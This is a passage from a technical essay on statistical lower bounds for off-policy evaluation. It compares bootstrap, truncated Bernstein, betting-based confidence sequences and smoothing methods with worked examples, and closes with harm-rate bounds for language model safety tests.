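The bootstrap imitates the first part by computing F(resample) − F(data). The second part, the model bias, cancels in this subtraction because the analyst fits the same kind of model to the data and to every resample, so both estimates are off by about the same amount.

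For example, suppose a drug's benefit equals the dose up to a dose of 1, then falls, reaching zero at a dose of 2. In the records, 99% of patients received doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% received 2. The target policy always gives 2, so its true performance is 0. An analyst fits a straight line to 10,000 records. Because most patients had low doses, the line slopes upward and predicts a benefit of 1.56 at a dose of 2. The bootstrap standard error is about 0.035, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 1.5. With a million records, the bound would be even higher.

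The problem here is that the straight line violates the condition that the features can represent the reward. Overlap is not the problem, since about 100 patients received the dose of 2, each with an importance weight of 100, and importance sampling gives an estimate of exactly 0. Kostrikov and Nachum added noise to the rewards to widen their intervals in small samples, but that would not reliably help here because the amount of noise is unrelated to the bias. In theory, enough noise covers the ordinary sampling error, but for a discount factor of 0.999, the amount they give as sufficient is over 1,200 times the largest possible reward.

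A doubly robust estimator would correct the direct method's bias in this example, because the weighted prediction errors of those 100 patients average −1.56, which cancels it. But the correction depends on the same weights that the direct method was meant to avoid. If the weights are so heavy-tailed that the important trajectories are missing from the data, so are their prediction errors, and the analyst has to justify the model by other means.

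## What does a bound that does not rely on the bootstrap cost?

Some bounds that don't use the bootstrap guarantee a 5% error rate at a fixed sample size for every distribution of non-negative importance-weighted returns, which none of the repairs so far can do. But they are lower than bootstrap bounds computed from the same data, so they need more data to reach the same value.

### Why a lower bound is possible at all

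*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists without some restriction on the distribution. In the version given in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000), any method that gives a finite interval with probability 1 for at least one distribution has zero worst-case coverage, even among distributions whose moments are all finite.

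The proof adds a rare, extreme value to the distribution. Suppose a policy returns 1 on almost every run, but minus one billion once in a million runs. Its mean return is about −999, yet 99% of data sets of 10,000 runs contain only ones. Making the rare loss larger lowers the mean as far as we like without changing those data sets. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) presents a version that also rules out one-sided lower bounds.

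If the values cannot be negative, a rare extreme value can only raise the mean, so a lower bound can be valid even though a useful upper bound is impossible. Importance weights are never negative, so an analyst only has to rescale the returns to be non-negative, as Thomas and colleagues did.

This restriction isn't enough to give the bootstrap a guarantee. Romano and Wolf show that bootstrap and normal intervals have a worst-case coverage of zero even for values between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is 1, and the return is 0 once in 1,000 runs and 1 otherwise. In 82% of data sets of 200 runs, every recorded return is 1, so every resample is the same and the lower bound is 1, which is above the true value of 0.999. The error is tiny here, but a guaranteed bound has to allow for it by leaving a margin even when all the recorded values are equal.

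### Cutting off the tail

The concentration inequality in the 2015 safety test comes from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The method caps each importance-weighted return Xᵢ at a limit c chosen in advance, giving Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), which lies between 0 and c. As with clipping before a bootstrap, this cannot raise the mean, so any valid lower bound on E[Y] is also a valid lower bound on V.

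For bounded variables such as Y, there is an inequality that uses the sample variance, known as an empirical Bernstein bound. With a single limit c, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ Ȳ − s_Y · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s_Y are the mean and standard deviation of the truncated values. At δ = 5%, the middle term is 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a normal approximation. The last term is the margin that remains when the sample variance is zero. The proof uses only the truncated values, so the variance of X can be infinite.

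This example uses the earlier weights with α = 1.5, P(W > t) = (3t)^(−1.5), and assumes that every return is 1. The table shows the results of substituting expected values into the formula for 10,000 trajectories.

| Limit c | Truncated mean | Deduction for variance | Deduction for range | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.930 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.86 |
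| 100 | 0.962 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.130 | 0.861 | below 0 |

A small c removes too much of the mean, and a large c makes the last term too big. The best choice depends on the distribution, but the theorem requires c to be chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the trajectories and use them to find the c with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the actual bound from the other 95%. They describe this rule as ad hoc, but the bound remains valid even if a bad choice of c makes it looser.

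### How much data the 2015 experiments needed

On a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 steps, the largest possible importance-weighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was 316 and the average was 0.191. A Bernstein bound with truncated returns gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. The same kind of bound without truncation gave −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the mean and the range, gave −5,831,000.

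Anderson's inequality, which puts a confidence band around the whole distribution function, gave 0.055. It depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, so it did much better than the two bounds that use the full range. It is still inefficient, though. Romano and Wolf calculate that for uniformly distributed data, Anderson's two-sided interval needs nearly six times as much data as an efficient one. They construct an interval that has guaranteed coverage for values in a known range and becomes as short as the normal interval in large samples. But with a range of 10^9.4, the sample would have to be enormous before that helped.

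A second experiment used an advertising simulator built from a large company's website data. Users rarely clicked, so most trajectories had a return of zero. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps and the new one about 0.086. The lower bound needed two million trajectories to reach 0.077, just above the existing policy's return. With five million, it rose to 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data in days or weeks, but few hospitals could collect that much.

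Finding a better policy on Mountain Car took 900 trajectories with the truncated bound (400 with cross-validation) and as few as 50 with BCa. The guarantee alone can't be assumed to explain this eighteenfold difference, because the larger figures come from the batch method and the 50 comes from the incremental Daedalus2, which also gathers new data and reuses its test set. Daedalus2 worked in batches of 50, so 50 was the smallest number it could have needed. The batch experiment tried only sample sizes of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000.

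The batch runs are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the bound. With 200 trajectories, the t-test and BCa versions already reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the guarantee required several times as much data on this task. Thomas and colleagues report that all three versions found an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories.

### Betting against a candidate value

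Later methods get much closer to the bootstrap by a different route. To test whether the policy's performance could be as low as v, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a share b of it on each trajectory. The stake is multiplied by Xᵢ/v and the rest stays as it is, so trajectory i multiplies the total wealth by

1 − b + b·Xᵢ/v

If v is the true performance, the expected value of this factor is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The wealth is never negative because Xᵢ is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of 1 exceeds 20 with probability at most 5%. We can therefore reject every v at which the wealth exceeds 20, and the smallest remaining v is a 95% lower bound. The bound does not require a maximum weight or a finite variance.

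The five importance-weighted returns from the first example were 2.56, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Suppose the analyst decided beforehand to stake half the wealth each time. At v = 0.16, the factors are 8.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.75, and their product is 19.1, just short of 20. At v = 0.15, the product is 23.5, so the lower bound is just under 0.16. That is above the studentized bootstrap's 0.05 and not far below the percentile method's 0.19, and it has a guarantee that neither has. The truncated Bernstein bound is negative for every c of at least 1, the range Thomas and colleagues allow.

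Staking half is a poor choice in large samples, where the gambler should stake less as v gets closer to the true value. The bound stays valid if each stake depends only on earlier trajectories, so the analyst can choose stakes using the data and still include every trajectory in the bound.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) applies this method to off-policy evaluation for single decisions. It adds a second bet on whether the average weight is 1, which the analyst knows to be true. Its main method assumes independent records, rewards between 0 and 1, and a known maximum weight.

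In a simulation of 1,000 sequences of 100,000 decisions, with weights as large as 100 and a second moment of 10, coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% from above. Without the second bet, coverage stayed higher than necessary, so the intervals were too wide. These results are for two-sided intervals, and a weight of 100 is mild compared with the products of weights over long horizons.

A confidence sequence also holds at all sample sizes at once. Ville's inequality extends Markov's to the whole history of the gambler's wealth, so the analyst can check the bound after every trajectory and stop at any time. For a fixed candidate policy, errors therefore don't accumulate over repeated tests. The guarantee does not cover a search that repeatedly uses the same test data to propose new candidates.

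Karampatziakis and colleagues used a confidence sequence to decide when to replace one image classifier with another. They needed an average of 657 decisions by the old classifier to conclude at the 99% level that the new one was better. An experiment that deployed both needed 440. The new classifier's advantage was large, about 17 percentage points, and a smaller one would take more data to detect.

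Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, modified the stronger versions of the method so that they no longer need a known maximum weight. In their example, most patients in a trial receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, so a bound that depended on the maximum of 1,000 would be needlessly wide. Their method also allows the behaviour policy to change in response to earlier data.

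The betting-based bounds can also include a reward model, but a doubly robust term can be very negative when the weight is large, which could make the gambler's wealth negative. The method therefore caps the prediction at k/w, so that no term is below −k. In the paper's simulations, a larger k made the intervals narrower in large samples and wider in small ones.

For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and colleagues' 90% betting intervals were narrower than those of the 2015 truncated bound, although they say the comparison isn't comprehensive. They also show that the betting intervals stopped containing a policy's true value when it changed abruptly after 1,000 decisions. The guarantee protects against heavy tails but not against a changing environment, the concern Thomas and colleagues raised to defend semi-safe methods. For that case, Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a different confidence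 sequence, which bounds the average value up to the present.

### Choosing the stakes

The bound is tighter when the stakes suit the data. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid choosing stakes by spreading the initial wealth over all constant stakes between 0 and 1. This does nearly as well as the best constant stake in hindsight. In the simpler of their two versions, the best stake's wealth has to reach √(π(n + 1))/δ instead of 1/δ. With n = 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 instead of 20.

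When the data have mild tails, we can express how loose these bounds are in standard errors. The wealth from the best stake is roughly exp(z²/2) when the estimate is z standard errors above v, so the z needed to reach a given threshold is about √(2 ln(threshold)). The table is for 10,000 trajectories and δ = 5%.

| Bound | Standard errors below the estimate | Data needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
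| Normal approximation | 1.64 | 1 |
| Betting, with the best stake known in advance | 2.45 | 2.2 times |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 2.72, plus the range term | at least 2.7 times |
| Betting, simpler bound by Ryu and colleagues | 4.04 | 6 times |

Rare, large weights can change the order. In the earlier example, an action with a weight of 1,000 always returns +1, and the true performance is 1. Suppose the data contain exactly the expected number of hits.

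| Trajectories | Hits | Truncated Bernstein | Betting, simpler bound by Ryu and colleagues | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | below 0 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 22,000 | 22 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The truncated bound cannot rise above zero with fewer than 22 hits, whatever the value of c, whereas the betting bound is positive after one hit. With 100 hits, the two are about equal, because the higher wealth threshold then lowers the betting bound as much as the range term lowers the truncated bound. The bootstrap bound is the highest throughout, but its error rate in this example was 6.3% with 900 trajectories.

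Ryu and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between their bound and the true value, which earlier work on betting methods for unbounded variables had not done. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap is at most the larger of √(48σ²F/n) and 12VF/n, where σ² is the variance of the importance-weighted return and F = ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ²). For 10,000 trajectories and δ = 5%, the first expression is 23 standard errors, so the theorem establishes the rate of convergence but greatly overstates the gap for ordinary data.

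The bound was tested as a way to choose among 48 policies on three classification data sets. In 50 repetitions of each setting, it was the best of three selection methods or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The test measured the quality of the chosen policy, not the bound's coverage. To make all 48 bounds hold at once, an analyst would divide δ by 48, which raises the logarithm of the wealth threshold by only 3.9.

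### Smoothing, empirical likelihood and self-normalization

Logarithmic smoothing, which Ryu and colleagues attribute to Sakhi and colleagues (2024), replaces each Xᵢ by ln(1 + βXᵢ)/β for some β > 0 fixed in advance. Small values hardly change, but large ones shrink to a logarithm. The proof of the lower bound is short. The expected value of 1 + βX is 1 + βV, which is at most exp(βV), so Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

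V ≥ (1/n) Σ ln(1 + βXᵢ)/β − ln(1/δ)/(nβ)

This is the betting bound with a constant stake, loosened slightly to give an explicit formula. In the example with α = 1.5, 10,000 trajectories and β = 0.01, it averages 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the best truncated bound.

β is hard to choose without knowing the distribution. The width also depends on the second moment of X instead of its variance, a difference that matters when every return is high and varies little. Ryu and colleagues consider harsher variants, including one they call freezing, which sets a term to zero when βXᵢ exceeds 1. Freezing improved policy learning in small samples, but in a safety test it discards the trajectories that most support a policy different from the old one.

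Empirical likelihood gives narrower intervals than all of these. As Karampatziakis and colleagues describe it, the method allows any distribution of weights and rewards with an average weight of 1. It includes a performance value in the interval if some distribution with that value fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. The cut-off for how much worse the fit can be comes from a chi-squared table, and for a one-sided 5% bound it corresponds to the usual 1.645 standard errors in large samples.

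The calculation is closely related to betting with the best stakes in hindsight, but its log-wealth threshold is 1.35 instead of 3.0. Betting needs the higher threshold for its finite-sample guarantee, while the lower one comes from a chi-squared cut-off that is only a large-sample approximation. Ryu and colleagues point out that Kuzborskij and colleagues observed intervals of this kind with coverage below the nominal level.

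The bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues has a finite-sample guarantee. It uses the self-normalized estimator and corrects for that estimator's bias towards the behaviour policy. Ryu and colleagues class it among the bounds with no known rate of convergence, so there is no general formula for how much data it needs. Its main advantage is that the self-normalized estimate often varies less than the ordinary importance-weighted estimate.

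### Long horizons and language models

A lower bound with a guarantee still cannot make up for trajectories missing from the sample. The truncated, smoothed and constant-stake bounds never exceed the average importance-weighted return. In the 50-step example with every return equal to 1, that average is 0.003 in a typical sample of 10,000, so the bounds are at most 0.003, while the true performance is 1. The bounds are correct, but they are so low that the policy would fail almost any safety test.

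Language models have the longest horizons, but a developer can often avoid importance weights by generating new responses from the candidate model and scoring them. The 2025 method for reinforcement learning from human feedback with high-confidence safety constraints uses Student's t-test for its safety bound.

Replacing the t-test with a guaranteed bound sometimes raises the upper bound on the rate of harm only slightly when every weight is 1 and each response is either harmful or not. If none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the sample variance is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is 0%. To test the hypothesis that a share v of responses is safe, a gambler can stake everything on each response being safe, which turns a starting wealth of 1 into v^(−1000). This exceeds 20 for every v below 99.7%, so the guaranteed upper bound is 0.3%.
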